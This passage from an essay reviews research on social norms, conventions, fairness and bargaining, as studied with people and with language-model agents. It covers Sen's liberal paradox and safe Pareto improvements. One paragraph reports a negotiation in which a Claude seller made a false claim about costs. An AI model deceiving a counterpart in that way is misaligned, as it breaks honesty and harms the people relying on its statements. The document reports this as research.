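Silly rules help members who know them but give newcomers more to learn. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could work out a community's arbitrary rules by watching and taking part. A newcomer answered difficult exam questions and could improve its answers by discussing them with two other agents. Those agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise they answered "No response."

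Newcomers that could only consult up to ten earlier discussions largely failed to follow the norms, even when they ran on a leading model. They did better with an added component that inferred norms and edited their answers to fit, but the results varied greatly with the kind of norm and the model behind the component. When the other agents also had irrelevant habits, newcomers copied these along with the norm. The better they followed the norm, the more habits they copied, and penalties for unnecessary copying did not stop them. Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues note that children do so less when copying has a downside or when they have another explanation for the action.

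Copying everything is a reasonable way to gain admission when the burden is small. It works badly when following every rule becomes too burdensome, because the agent cannot tell which rules it can safely drop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned of this problem in 2018.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can also create conventions of their own. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired models at random from groups of 24 to 200. Each model in a pair chose a name from a list, earning points if the two choices matched and losing points otherwise. Each model had a record of only its own recent encounters and was not told that it belonged to a group. Nearly all the models in a group still came to use the same name.

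Groups of models sometimes favoured a particular name even when the individual models showed no initial preference for it. The bias came from how the models responded to successes and failures. Testing each model separately would therefore not reveal which conventions a group will adopt.

The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched to that name. A simplified rule shows how this can happen. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever of two names it met more often in its last five encounters, and 25% of a large group is committed to the new name. About 10% of the ordinary agents will have met the new name at least three times and will start to use it. This raises the new name's share to 33%, then to 40% and 49%, until everyone uses it. If only 15% are committed, the share stalls at about 20%.

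In the experiment, the share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from a few per cent of the group to more than half, depending on the model and the convention. In a 2018 experiment with people, Damon Centola, Baronchelli and colleagues found a tipping point at about 25%. A few stubborn agents can move a group off a bad convention or impose one on it. The models all had the goal of matching and knew the scoring, so the results show that conventions can arise without central direction, but not that they can reconcile hidden or conflicting interests.

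### Appropriateness instead of shared values

Some researchers propose basing AI design on norms instead of shared values. Joel Leibo and colleagues do so in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). People behave differently with friends, with family and at the office. According to the theory, they mostly decide how to act by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this. An AI system could likewise learn what is appropriate in each setting without first determining which ultimate values are correct.

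In a 2025 paper that compares social progress to sewing a patchwork quilt, Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption that people would agree on a single morality if they reasoned together under ideal conditions. People who will never share a morality may still agree on how a library assistant should behave. Leibo and colleagues want developers to fit AI systems to their context, let communities customise them, keep adapting them, and spread authority over them among many bodies.

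*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, argues against using preferences as the target for AI alignment, because people often work out their preferences as they go along and may hold values that cannot be compared on a single scale. It proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

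Roles can replace a good deal of knowledge about individuals. A pharmacist can serve a stranger well by checking the dose and possible interactions, without asking about the customer's plans. But roles and norms leave gaps that only personal knowledge can fill. Anna can follow a norm of giving presents by sending Bo a parcel, but she needs to know his tastes to choose honey, which he likes, over tea, which he has no use for.

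### When the norm is unjust

A convention can last even if it treats some people badly. Suppose the member of the older family always chooses the meeting place in Anna and Bo's town. Anna's family is older, so she gets 2 every time and Bo gets 1, but he would get nothing if he went to the harbour alone. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor uses models like this to show that visible differences between groups can lead to unequal conventions even if nobody starts out prejudiced.

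Some conventions do great harm. In 1996 the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that Chinese families bound their daughters' feet because they expected no respectable family to accept a bride with unbound feet. Reformers organised parents who promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. On Mackie's account, these promises let families give up the practice together when none could do so alone, and it collapsed within about a generation.

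An AI system that had learned what was appropriate from those families would have recommended binding. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a milder version of this objection. Developers may train robots on texts such as children's stories, which can contain parenting norms that people have abandoned, and the robots may then help preserve those norms.

Leibo and colleagues can reply that norms change and that their proposal includes continual adaptation and many centres of authority. Those features help people who have a voice in some community, but they give a system no reason to side with a daughter whom every authority around her ignores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a stronger reply, because they ask which standards the affected people could agree to, and the daughter is one of those people. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) similarly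 treats rules as stored results of such agreements. A system could then reconsider a rule when circumstances change, as when an "emergency vehicles only" sign is still up after the emergency is over.

Norms lose some of their main advantage if a system has to judge them by what people would agree to. In ordinary cases, a norm can save the system the effort of learning what matters to people, but the system needs some of that knowledge to work out whether they would agree to the norm.

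### When sanctions do not reach

Norms that require sacrifice are also less effective on agents that others cannot punish. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, the only sanction was silence, which would not harm a newcomer who could answer the questions alone. A program that can return under a new name loses little from a bad reputation. An agent much stronger than its neighbours may have nothing to fear from them (see "Friendliness towards agents one does not need or understand").

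Groups of AI agents may not set up effective sanctions among themselves either. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that language-model agents reached by deliberation with rules that emerged from an evolutionary search. In 30 deliberations, the agents proposed penalties but left them to the simulation or an overseer, and never proposed that anyone pay a cost to punish another agent. The evolutionary search did produce rules for punishment by peers. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, many people paid to punish others without an outside authority.

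Leibo and colleagues' theory suggests another way to make norms effective. If people follow norms mostly out of habit, developers might train an AI system to do the same, so that it would behave well even when nobody could punish it. The habit would then depend on the system's training instead of its neighbours' power to punish it, and strangers would have to trust its developer. They could not easily check for the habit themselves, because while punishment remains possible, an agent that follows norms from habit behaves just like one that fears punishment.

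## Disagreement about what counts as fair

When Anna and Bo feel equally strongly about where to meet, a coin toss is an obvious compromise. The choice is harder if one place has a larger total benefit and the other has a more equal split. Suppose the market is worth 4 to Anna and 1 to Bo, while the harbour is worth 2 to each.

| | Bo goes to the market | Bo goes to the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna goes to the market** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
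| **Anna goes to the harbour** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues use this game in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) to show why willingness to cooperate is not enough. Anna and Bo both want to meet, and each may sincerely want to be fair, but reasonable ideas of fairness favor different meeting places.

| Principle | Choice | Anna | Bo | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
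| Greatest total | Market | 4 | 1 | The total is 5, against 4 at the harbour |
| Best result for the worse-off player | Harbour | 2 | 2 | The worse-off player gets 2, against 1 at the market |
| Greatest product | Fair coin | 3 | 1.5 | The product is 4.5, against 4 at either place |

A welfare function is a formula that ranks outcomes by combining everyone's payoffs. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the payoffs, counting each as a gain over what the player gets if bargaining fails (here, nothing). Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 rule also picks the fair coin, because the coin gives each player the same share, 75%, of the most they could get.

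All of these principles are impartial, meaning that they rank outcomes the same way regardless of which player is Anna and which is Bo. Impartiality rules out some demands. Suppose one option gave Anna 15 and Bo 10, and another gave Anna 1 and Bo 11. Bo could not defend the second option on impartial grounds, because both the better-off and the worse-off player do better under the first. But impartiality does not settle the choice between payoffs of 4 and 1 and payoffs of 2 each. If Anna's agent maximises the total and Bo's agent protects the worse-off player, she goes to the market, he goes to the harbour, and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that selfish agents can fail in the same way if each plays its part in an equilibrium that is only slightly better for itself.

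### Agents trained on different principles

Companies may train their agents separately without agreeing on which principle the agents should follow. Stastny and colleagues simulated this in four environments. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins on a grid, and each agent has a colour and loses points when the other takes a coin of that colour.

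The other two environments were the meeting game above, played repeatedly, and a modified Coin Game. In this Coin Game, the agents can collect some coins only by moving onto them together, which benefits one agent more than the other. Always collecting the shared coins produces the greatest total reward. Under a principle that also counts inequality, the agent that benefits less can take some coins for itself.

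The agents learned by one of two methods. Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) adjusts an agent's behaviour to account for how its partner will learn in response, and has no explicit welfare function. The other method adapts tit for tat to complicated environments. The agent learns a cooperative plan that maximises a chosen welfare function, and learns how to punish partners who depart from that plan.

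In the two environments with one obvious form of cooperation, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the other two, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if both followed the same welfare function, and much worse if they followed different ones. In the modified Coin Game, a score of 0 means that cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result by whichever of the two welfare functions rates it higher. Two tit-for-tat agents that maximised the total scored 0.82. When one maximised the total and the other also counted inequality, they scored 0.12. When the agents swapped welfare functions, they scored 0.92, perhaps because an agent that will give something up for its partner does not clash with a partner that requires nothing from it.

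Some of the damage occurred because the tit-for-tat agents treated some moves that followed an impartial principle as defection and punished their partners for them.

### Adapting to another principle

Stastny and colleagues then built what they call norm-adaptive agents, which could change principles. Each agent starts with one welfare function from a list of acceptable ones. If its partner seems to be following a different principle, the agent picks again from its list. It punishes only behaviour that it cannot explain in this way.

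In the worst pairing in the modified Coin Game, letting the second agent follow either principle raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. Two adaptable agents scored 0.91. In the repeated meeting game, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no principle in common. If Anna and Bo both accept either place and each picks again at random after every failure, they miss each other once on average before they settle on one.

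However, a stubborn partner can exploit an adaptable agent. Suppose that before the repeated game begins, each developer decides whether its agent will be flexible or insist on its favourite place. The average payoffs, excluding the first few rounds, are as follows.

| | Bo's agent is flexible | Bo's agent insists on the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Anna's agent insists on the market** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

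Choosing how flexible to be is another bargaining problem, because each developer does best by insisting if the other is flexible and by being flexible if the other insists.

Better programming cannot remove this difficulty. Suppose Bo's agent plays its part of an equilibrium in which Anna gets 2. By the definition of equilibrium, Anna's agent can then get her at most 2. If Anna's agent likewise plays its part of an equilibrium in which Bo gets 1, his agent can get him at most 1. Two agents that follow different principles and cannot be exploited therefore get at most 2 and 1, which is worse for both than the fair coin. To do better against a wider range of partners, an agent has to accept some risk of exploitation.

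### When needs are hidden

The agents in these experiments knew each other's rewards, which Stastny and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. Strangers have to rely on what they tell each other. Suppose Anna and Bo can use a weighted coin, and Anna falsely claims that the harbour is worth only 0.5 to her.

| Principle | Chance of the market if Anna is honest | Chance of the market if she lies |
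|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 100% | 100% |
| Best result for the worse-off player | 0% | 33% |
| Greatest product | 50% | 93% |

If they maximise the total, Anna already gets her way, but Bo has a reason to lie. By tripling all his numbers, he can raise the harbour's apparent total to 8 and the market's only to 7. Exaggerating payoffs helps a player under this principle, while understating them helps under the one that protects the worse-off player. If they maximise the product, Bo's lie doesn't affect the choice, because tripling one player's payoffs triples every product and leaves their order unchanged. Anna's lie can still change it, because she alters how the harbour compares with the market.

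Hidden payoffs also make it harder to tell which principle of fairness another agent is following. Bo could be insisting on the harbour out of concern for the worse-off player or out of selfishness. Even someone who knows his payoffs may be unable to tell which, because either motive would lead him to choose the harbour. If his payoffs are private, he can choose the place first and then claim payoffs that justify it. But ignoring all such claims would be unfair to people with real needs. The Valencian syndics could at least look at a farmer's crops, but most preferences leave less visible evidence.

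Language models already make claims of this kind. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes two examples from negotiations. In one, two GPT-5.1 agents had full information, and one of them challenged a claim about fairness. The other was between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with very little information, and it included a false claim about costs. These examples do not show how common such claims are.

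### What people accept

The ultimatum game is a simple way to study what people consider fair. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A purely selfish player would accept any positive amount, but people often turn down offers they find unfair.

In 2001 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported results from ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% in the Indonesian whaling village of Lamalera. The Machiguenga accepted nearly all offers, although most were low. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often rejected offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift in these societies can put someone in the giver's debt, so a generous offer may be unwelcome. On average, offers were higher in groups that were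 more involved in markets and in groups whose livelihoods depended more on cooperation beyond the family.

Henrich and his colleagues published later rounds in 2006 and 2010. In the 2006 round, some people in every population gave up money to punish unequal offers, but populations varied greatly in their willingness to do so. In the 2010 round, people in communities that bought more of their food tended to make more equal offers.

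These studies show that standards differ and suggest that an ordinary offer in one place might be rejected in another, but they did not test this directly because players and their partners came from the same society. A high offer may also reflect fear of rejection rather than a belief that equal shares are right. In either case, a stranger who does not know the local standard could easily lose a deal that both sides wanted.

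People can also disagree about what they should divide equally. In 1996 John Kagel, Chung Kim and Donald Moser had pairs of players divide 100 chips. In some games, each chip was worth 30 cents to the proposer and 10 cents to the other player. Splitting the chips equally gave the proposer 15 dollars and the other player 5. To split the money equally, the proposer had to give away 75 chips.

When only the proposers knew what the chips were worth to each side, they offered close to half of them, and the other players usually accepted what looked like an equal split. When both players knew, some thought an equal split meant equal chips and others thought it meant equal money, and rejections became unusually common. Hiding the payoffs made agreement easier only because it kept one side from seeing how unequal the deal was, so the rate of agreement alone is a poor basis for judging a procedure.

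### Fairness as each side sees it

Two sides can disagree about what is fair even when they have the same information. In a 1997 review, Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein described experiments in which pairs of people played the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, with the injured rider suing the driver for $100,000. Both players read the same documents, and both lost money if they could not settle. Even so, the settlement that players in the rider's role considered fair was, on average, about $17,700 higher than the one that players in the driver's role considered fair.

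When people learned their roles before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. This suggests that people interpret evidence in their own favour as they read it. In another experiment, asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case reduced failures to settle from 35% to 4%.

A study of teachers' pay negotiations in Pennsylvania found a similar bias outside the laboratory. Union leaders and school boards named different districts as comparable to their own, and the districts the unions named paid more. Strikes were more likely where the two lists differed more.

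People who judge fairness this way need not be lying, so an incentive to be honest would not correct them. Judging it this way can also lead two sides who accept the same principle to disagree about what it requires.

### Language models and fair agreements

Language models instructed to be fair can still fail to agree. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), models bargaining over road space reached agreement in 69.4% of 1,080 trials. Agreement was generally more common when the instructions emphasised fairness than when both agents had aggressive aims.

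Agreement also depends on which side has the fair objective. In a set of 135 trials, *Sharing the Road* (2026) compared cases where only the self-driving cars had this objective with cases where only the human-driven cars had it. The agreement rates differed by about 29 percentage points. The gap fell to about 16 points when the researchers removed background knowledge about traffic from the instructions. An agent may take fairness to mean allowing for different safety needs instead of giving up road space, so two agents with the same instruction can still make incompatible demands.

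Agreements are not necessarily fair or efficient. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models as buyers and sellers on 160 tasks. Claude came close to the greatest possible total gain 21.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 14.5% of the time. Only about 8% of each model's results also met a fairness standard based on the Nash product. That standard was fairly loose, since it allows one side to take up to about 72% of the total gain when that total is as large as possible.

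According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people made concessions out of a sense of fairness, while language models accepted most offers. Programs that calculated their best move from probabilities bargained hard for their own gain and often rejected offers. Total gains could be similar even though the behaviour was very different.

### Agreeing on a procedure first

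People who disagree about outcomes may still agree on a procedure for choosing one. The lawsuit experiments suggest that agreement is easiest before people know whom the procedure will favour.

People who do not know their own positions cannot favour themselves, but they can still disagree about risk. Suppose Anna and Bo have to choose a place before they know who will have which payoffs. The market offers an equal chance of 4 or 1, which is 2.5 on average, while the harbour offers a certain 2. Someone who cares only about the average will choose the market, and a more cautious person may choose the harbour. Harsanyi used this kind of choice in the 1950s to defend maximising the total. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own positions, but he concluded that they would protect the worst-off.

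Strangers usually know their own positions already. They can come closer to not knowing them by agreeing on a procedure for a long series of future disputes, as long as neither can predict who will benefit more. They also need to trust whoever carries out the procedure, whether by tossing a coin or hearing a case.

### Taking turns

When people play the meeting game repeatedly, they often alternate between the two places. With the payoffs above, alternating gives Anna an average of 3 and Bo an average of 1.5, the same as flipping a fair coin. No one has to reveal how strongly they feel. But the relationship has to last long enough for both to get their turns, and alternating doesn't adjust for weeks when one of them has an urgent need.

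Early language models were bad at taking turns. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that they did poorly in games that required coordination. In such a game, GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, according to the review in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). It coordinated much better when prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

The difficulty varies between models. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 approached near-perfect coordination over repeated rounds, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages consistently improved coordination in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the game where players prefer different outcomes, agents that could talk coordinated less overall than agents that could not. The evidence for the second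 result is weaker because the researchers ran fewer trials of that game. These models are older, and current ones may do better.

### Improvements that leave nobody worse off

A compromise can fail because the parties disagree about what will happen without one. If Anna is 90% sure that Bo will give way, she expects 3.6 from insisting on the market. If he is equally sure that she will give way, he expects 1.8 from insisting on the harbour. With a fair coin toss, she would expect only 3 and he would expect only 1.5, so both refuse it.

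In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way around this disagreement, which they called a safe Pareto improvement. The parties change the consequences of bargaining so that, however it turns out, nobody is worse off than they would have been without the change, and someone may be better off. The parties don't have to agree on how the original bargaining would have ended.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants that arrange a meeting and can read each other's code. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant's employer and 1 to the other's, and the second slot reverses these values. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and there is no meeting if the assistants disagree. They can both follow this procedure:

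1. Work out which slots the two programs would choose by default.
2. If they would choose the same efficient slot, keep it.
3. If they would clash, check whether both programs accept the same replacement, such as the third slot.
4. If they do, take the replacement. Otherwise, keep to the original choices.

This improvement also makes insisting less risky. Before, an assistant that insisted on its favourite slot risked getting 0. Now it gets at least 1, which is the most it could have got by giving way. If both assistants insist as a result, they may end up with a meeting worth 1 to each instead of one worth 3 to one and 1 to the other. The improvement is therefore safe only if the assistants don't change their original demands in response.

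DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player's willingness to renegotiate will not make its partner bargain harder. Under assumptions of this kind, they prove that each player loses nothing by accepting improvements up to the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the example, this guarantees each employer at least 1.

### Keeping the incentives the same

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) addresses the problem of harder bargaining by preserving the structure of the original game. Each player's new payoffs must equal the old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This does not change the player's preferences, so the player has the same reasons to insist or give way as before.

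The players first make binding commitments about what they will do after each possible result. They then write down the choices they would have made in the original game. If Anna and Bo can pay each other in the units of their payoffs, the method works as follows in their meeting game.

| What they write down | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "market" | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | Meet at the market |
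| Both write "harbour" | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | Meet at the market, and Anna pays Bo 1 |
| They write different places | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | Meet at the market two times in five, and Bo then pays Anna 1 |

Anna's new payoffs are half the old ones plus 2, and Bo's have not changed. By Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorem, no improvement of this kind can help Bo in this game. He might reasonably call the arrangement unfair and refuse it, even though refusing gains him nothing.

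An outsider can help both gain. Anna and Bo commit to meeting at the market every time and paying the outsider whatever the result they wrote down would have wasted. This is 0 if both wrote "market", 1 if both wrote "harbour" and 5 if they wrote different places. They also pay each other enough to restore their original payoffs. If the outsider expects them to agree on each place 40% of the time and write different places 20% of the time, this promise is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4. Anna and Bo can sell it to the outsider for up to that amount and split the money. The outsider must have no influence on their choices, and they should not learn the price until afterwards, since they could infer from it how likely the outsider thought they were to write different places.

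Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the versions without an outsider on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Payments made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable, but also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because money lets the players divide the gain in many ways. The players can therefore still disagree about what is fair, but if they do not settle on an improvement, they can play the original game.

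All these calculations require the players to know each other's payoffs. Anna's payment of 1 exactly compensates Bo for going to the market instead of the harbour. If his payoffs were private, he could claim to need 2, and if she paid too little, the improvement would no longer be safe.

### Redirecting threats

One kind of safe Pareto improvement needs less information about the underlying dispute. Suppose a rival threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bo's business unless he leaves the local market. Bo could make his AI agent care as much about preventing the rival from burning 100 dollars as about preventing the advertisements. Researchers call this added aim a surrogate goal. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and Bo suffers no harm if the rival carries out the threat.

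Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, used 101 scenarios to test four ways of giving language models a surrogate goal. Further training and a three-step procedure both worked much better than a simple instruction. In the three-step procedure, one prompt detects the substitute threat, a second translates it into the ordinary threat, and a third asks the model to respond to the translation. Because the model making the final decision never sees the substitute threat, it has no reason to treat the threat as harmless. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour. All the experiments with further training used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

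Bo does not have to work out whether the threat would succeed or what a fair settlement would be. But the substitute has to require as much from the rival as the original threat does, and the rival has to believe that Bo's agent will respond to both the same way. If the rival doubts this, the original threat is still the better choice.

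## Preferences about how others live

Anna and Bo need a fair way to choose a meeting place because they have to choose it together, but if each has their own kitchen, each can decide alone how to paint it. The usual answer to disagreement about values likewise gives each agent sole control over some things, such as its body, home and property, and lets agents trade when both sides agree.

### Hayek's case for separate spheres

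The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known argument for this arrangement. In a 1945 essay, he wrote that when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people all over the world use less of it, although hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), he extended the argument from knowledge to aims. Rules of property and contract mostly forbid certain acts and leave people to pursue whatever they like, so lawmakers can write them without knowing what anyone wants. Hayek thought that people with different aims had been rivals for the same resources until barter let them be useful to one another.

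Anna and Bo sent each other the wrong parcels because each had to guess the other's taste. In a market, Anna sells her honey and buys tea, Bo sells his tea and buys honey, and neither has to guess. Their different tastes even help, because each places little value on what the other wants.

Some worthwhile sales still fail because buyers and sellers don't know how much the other values the good, as Myerson and Satterthwaite proved, and people can disagree about where the borders should run or who should own what. But Hayek's argument also depends on people caring mainly about their own spheres. When smoke from Bo's chimney drifts into Anna's garden, they can adjust the border, for instance with a rule about filters. The solution is less clear when nothing crosses the border. Anna may be upset by the mere thought of Bo reading a certain book or praying to a certain god behind closed doors.

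The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about how others live "external preferences", in contrast to "personal preferences" about one's own life. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, argues that a liberal society should give external preferences no weight of their own. He would still let people object to pornography on public display, because they may have moral reasons for not wanting to encounter it themselves. They could not object to what a neighbour reads at home.

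### The prude, the lewd reader and the book

Disregarding external preferences can make everyone worse off by their own standards. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for making collective choices can meet all of these conditions:

1. The rule works whatever preferences people have (unrestricted domain).
2. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule never chooses the second when the first is available (the weak Pareto principle).
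3. At least two people each have at least one pair of outcomes that is their own business. Whichever of the two that person prefers, the rule never chooses the other when the preferred one is available (minimal liberalism).

Sen's example involves a prude, a lewd reader, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would hate to read the book, but would hate even more to think of the lewd reader enjoying it. The lewd reader would like to read it, but would get even more enjoyment from the prude's discomfort at reading it.

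| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it |
| **Lewd reader** | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

The conditions rule out every outcome in turn:

1. Whether the lewd reader reads the book or nobody does is the lewd reader's business. He prefers to read it, so the rule cannot choose "nobody".
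2. Whether the prude reads it or nobody does is the prude's business. He prefers not to, so the rule cannot choose "the prude".
3. Both would rather have the prude read it than the lewd reader, so the rule cannot choose "the lewd reader".

Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, points out that the economist Ben Fine saw a resemblance to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The resemblance is easy to see if there are two copies of the book, so that each person decides separately whether to read it. If each cares twice as much about what the other reads as about what they read themselves, the payoffs on a suitable scale are as follows, with the prude's first.

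| | Lewd reader abstains | Lewd reader reads |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Prude abstains** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prude does better to abstain and the lewd reader does better to read, whatever the other does. They end up with 1 each, although they could have had 2 each if the prude had read and the lewd reader had abstained.

If each cared only half as much about the other's reading as about their own, both would prefer the outcome in which the lewd reader reads and the prude does not. Separate spheres would then give them the best outcome they could jointly achieve. In this example, Hayek's assumption requires only that people care less about each other's lives than about their own. That may not be enough when many people are involved. If a hundred neighbours each mind Bo's reading a twentieth as much as he enjoys it, their combined distress is five times his enjoyment.

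Some philosophers instead define freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power to interfere. According to *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, this republican idea of freedom leads to a version of the same paradox, and restricting the preferences people may have does not easily resolve it.

### Trading rights away

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights. The prude and the lewd reader could then sign a contract under which the prude reads the book and the lewd reader does not. A liberal who stopped them would be interfering with a bargain between consenting adults.

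Gibbard's formal rule works without a contract. A person waives a right if using it would let others, by exercising their own rights or by unanimous preference, bring about an outcome that the person likes no better than the one they rejected. If the prude insisted on not reading, so that nobody read, the lewd reader would exercise his right to read, which is the outcome the prude likes least. The prude therefore waives his right. The lewd reader keeps his, because the outcome he rejects by using it, "nobody reads", is his worst. The rule resolves the contradiction by choosing the outcome in which the prude reads.

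This solution depends on when people waive their rights. The economist Jerry Kelly thought it more reasonable for people to waive a right only if using it would leave them strictly worse off. Suzumura proved that, with Kelly's change, no rule can respect these rights for all possible preferences. Gibbard's rule also requires knowing everyone's rankings to work out how people would respond to each other. Separate spheres appealed to strangers because they made this knowledge unnecessary.

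Sen objected that when personal rights and unanimous preferences conflict in Gibbard's system, personal rights always give way. Chang replies that this happens only when the people concerned put their external preferences first, and that a liberal should respect their priorities. Sen also suggested that two people who believed in minding their own business might refuse the deal even if it would make both happier. Chang answers that they would then not prefer the deal, all things considered, so refusing it would not violate the Pareto principle. They disagree partly about what a preference is. Sen means happiness or desire here, while Chang means what people would choose after weighing everything, including their principles.

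Sen's own solution was to limit the Pareto principle. In Suzumura's reconstruction, a liberal wants society to count only the parts of their ranking that fit with what others want in their own spheres. Under those wishes, the lewd reader reading the book comes first, nobody reading it second, and the prude reading it last. A liberal prude would still dislike the lewd reader's pleasure but would not ask society to act on this dislike. There would then be no unanimous preference to count in favour of making the prude read, so the lewd reader could have the book. One liberal in the society is enough to remove the contradiction, as long as the rights themselves don't conflict.

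### Keeping the contract

If the prude and the lewd reader sign the agreement, the lewd reader still gains by borrowing another copy, and the prude by turning the pages without reading them. Sen pointed out that the lewd reader may be unable to make sure that the prude reads the book. To enforce the agreement, someone would have to watch both of them at home, which would destroy the privacy that the rights protected.

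Chang treats this as a practical difficulty that doesn't affect whether the trade would be good if it could happen. But people who do not know each other's preferences also have to find out whether there is anything to trade. Chang cites work by the economist Edi Karni showing that cheats can manipulate Gibbard's scheme. Suppose the prude would pay 1.5 to prevent a reading that is worth 1 to the lewd reader. A neighbour with no interest in the book could then order a copy and offer, for a fee, not to open it. The prude can't tell the real reader from the fraud, and each payment would encourage more people to threaten to read. Paying a seller for honey avoids this problem because the seller has to give up the honey.

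### Rights as constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a different lesson in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In Sen's theorem, a right influences how society ranks outcomes. For Nozick, people exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and society chooses only among the possibilities that remain. If the prude chooses not to read the book and the lewd reader chooses to read it, society has nothing left to decide.

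Another of Gibbard's results helps to explain the appeal of this view. Suppose Anna and Bo may each paint their own front door white or yellow. Anna wants the doors to match, and Bo wants them to differ. If both doors are white, Bo has a right to the outcome in which his is yellow. Anna then has a right to the outcome in which hers is yellow too, and so on for ever. If rights rank outcomes, Anna's and Bo's rights contradict each other, even without the Pareto principle. If rights are only permissions, they don't conflict, because each person may repaint their own door as often as they like, though Anna and Bo may never be satisfied.

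Suzumura traces a family of later theories to Nozick's remark. These theories describe rights as the moves open to each player in a game. They remove the contradiction, but the two readers still end up with 1 each instead of 2. Their advantage is that strangers have to know only who owns what. Dworkin gave another reason to accept such rights. A vote cannot separate what people want for themselves from what they want for others, so a society that intends to disregard external preferences has to protect certain choices in advance.

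### Opposed and hostile preferences

Unlike the two readers, some people cannot strike a bargain that helps both. Suppose Anna wants a statue removed from the town square, Bo wants it to stay, and neither cares about anything else. Any change that makes one better off makes the other worse off, so both outcomes are Pareto-optimal and no procedure can help both. Learning each other's preferences perfectly would only confirm this.

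Such strict opposition is rare because it has to cover everything at stake. If both also want to avoid a riot, they share an interest in settling the matter peacefully, like the two states in Fearon's account of war. If Bo cares more about the school than the statue, they can trade one for the other. Negotiators also tend to see more opposition than there is, so a quarrel is weak evidence that the two sides' interests are strictly opposed.

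Hostility reduces the possible gains more directly. Suppose Anna counts every unit that Bo gains as a loss of *h* to herself, and he feels the same about her gains. A deal that brings her *x* and him *y* is then worth *x* − *hy* to her and *y* − *hx* to him. If *h* is 0.5, a deal that brings each of them 3 is still worth 1.5 to each. A deal that brings her 5 and him 2 is worth −0.5 to him, so he refuses it. In general, both accept a deal only if the smaller gain is more than *h* times the larger. When *h* is 0.9, they can trade only on nearly equal terms, and when *h* is 1, they are strictly opposed.

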